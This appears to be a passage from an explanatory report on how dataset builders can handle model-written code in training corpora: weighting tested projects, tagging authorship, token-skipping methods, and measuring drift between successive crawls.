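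Running a project's tests before training on its code protects later models from errors that the tests detect, whether a person or a model made them. It also takes a lot of computing and engineering work, because each project may need its own database, operating system or old library versions. Many projects have no tests, so discarding all untested code would leave a narrow selection of software. Keeping that code but giving tested code more weight avoids this problem.

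Giving more weight to code from projects with passing tests can raise the model-written share of the training data. Suppose that 20 per cent of new code comes from such projects, and that models wrote 45 per cent of it because developers often have agents write tests. If models wrote 30 per cent of all new code, tripling the weight of the tested code raises their share of the training data to 34 per cent. That may be worthwhile if the tested code is better, but the tests won't correct a shared preference for one library or naming style.

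### Keeping model code with a label

Deleting files is hard to reverse if a detector is wrong. A dataset builder could instead store the detector's score, any co-author line and the date next to each file, and let each laboratory decide how to use them. *daVinci-LLM* gives a simple example of such labeling by naming its synthetic code separately.

During training, a tag before each file marking it as human-written or model-written could help a model learn the two kinds of code separately. The laboratory could then use the human tag when it wants less of the model style. Tagging model-written files instead of removing them also keeps examples of new libraries that might exist mainly in model-written projects. But the tags depend on accurate records of who wrote each file, and wrongly tagging generated code as human would teach the model to treat that code as human-written.

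Another approach changes the training method and needs no labels. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, skip every token that the model predicts with a probability above some threshold, such as 90 per cent. Models tend to give higher probabilities to their own output, so skipping these tokens reduces its influence. In experiments, small text models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance collapsed. The method may help less with code, because syntax makes many tokens predictable in human programs too.

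### Authorship or quality

The case for ignoring authorship is that a later model learns the same mistake from defective code, such as an obsolete import, whether a person or a model wrote it. He and colleagues reviewed 114 papers and found recurring links between defects in training data, such as vulnerabilities and obsolete functions, and defects in generated code. Human code also has many defects, and in the matched comparison described earlier it had more warnings per line than AI-labelled code.

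Removing model-written code could also make a training set less useful. If agents write most new projects, they may also write many of the first public examples of a new library. Removing these examples keeps the model's habits out of the corpus but delays the next model in learning the library. Verified synthetic problems have produced large improvements in contest programming, so model authorship alone is a weak reason to reject correct code.

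However, quality checks assess one file at a time, while the feedback loop can change the corpus as a whole. If a thousand projects each sensibly chose the same library, all would pass their tests, and no check on a single file would detect that alternatives were disappearing. Quality filters can even speed this up by favouring AI-written code. The Common Pile, for example, keeps "educational and well-documented" code, and files labelled as AI-written tend to contain more comments than human ones.

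Authorship matters because human code can supply choices that don't depend on earlier models. But human authorship doesn't guarantee that independence, since people imitate models and accept their recommendations. Model builders would therefore do better to judge individual files by correctness and the whole collection by its variety. Authorship records are most useful for estimating how much of the code came from models, weighting the data, and protecting a reserve of human-written code. Given the error rates above, they are a poor reason to delete large amounts of otherwise good code.

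### Detecting harmful drift between collections

A builder who collects code every few months can look for drift before training a large model. The most direct test is to train a small model on the new collection, have it write a fixed set of programs, and compare the features of those programs with those of the collection. The gap is an estimate of the calibration error δ, and the test doesn't require knowing who wrote each file. The small model may differ from the final product, so the builder should repeat the test after fine-tuning.

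| Measure in new projects | Change that should prompt an investigation |
|---|---|
| Share of the leading library for each common task | Keeps rising when developers let an assistant choose |
| Average difference between projects, in wording and in function | Falls in both, especially in function |
| Functions that do the same job in different words | More repetition than near-duplicate removal detects |
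| Removed modules, undefined variables and ignored errors | More per thousand files |
| Code in rare languages and for little-used libraries | Falls in absolute amount as well as share |

Dataset builders should compare new projects separately, because old code hides recent changes. If new code makes up 20 per cent of a collection and a library's share of that new code rises by five percentage points, its share of the whole collection rises by only one. A repository's creation date is a rough guide to the age of its code, since old repositories also receive new code.

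Changes in the collection process can look like drift. The Stack v3 compares files across languages when it removes near-duplicates, whereas The Stack v2 handled each language separately and had a bug that discarded too many files. A builder can separate these effects from real changes in the code by running the new process on the old crawl and comparing the results. The builder also needs to test any retrained detector on a fixed set of old human-written files, so that a rise in false alarms isn't mistaken for a rise in model-written code.

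A builder can measure small changes with samples of reasonable size. If the builder samples 10,000 projects from each collection, and use of a naming style varies between projects with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points. A drift of two points would then be easy to detect. Related projects by the same developers would make the comparison less precise.

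After measuring a change, the builder still needs to test whether it does harm. The builder could train two small models, identical except that only one sees the suspect code, and compare them on rare languages, recent libraries and programs with hidden tests. He et al. note that few studies isolate one property of a dataset in this way. If the models perform equally well, the builder can keep the code and continue to watch the trend. If the model trained on the suspect code performs worse, reducing that code's weight is less drastic than removing every file that a detector flags.
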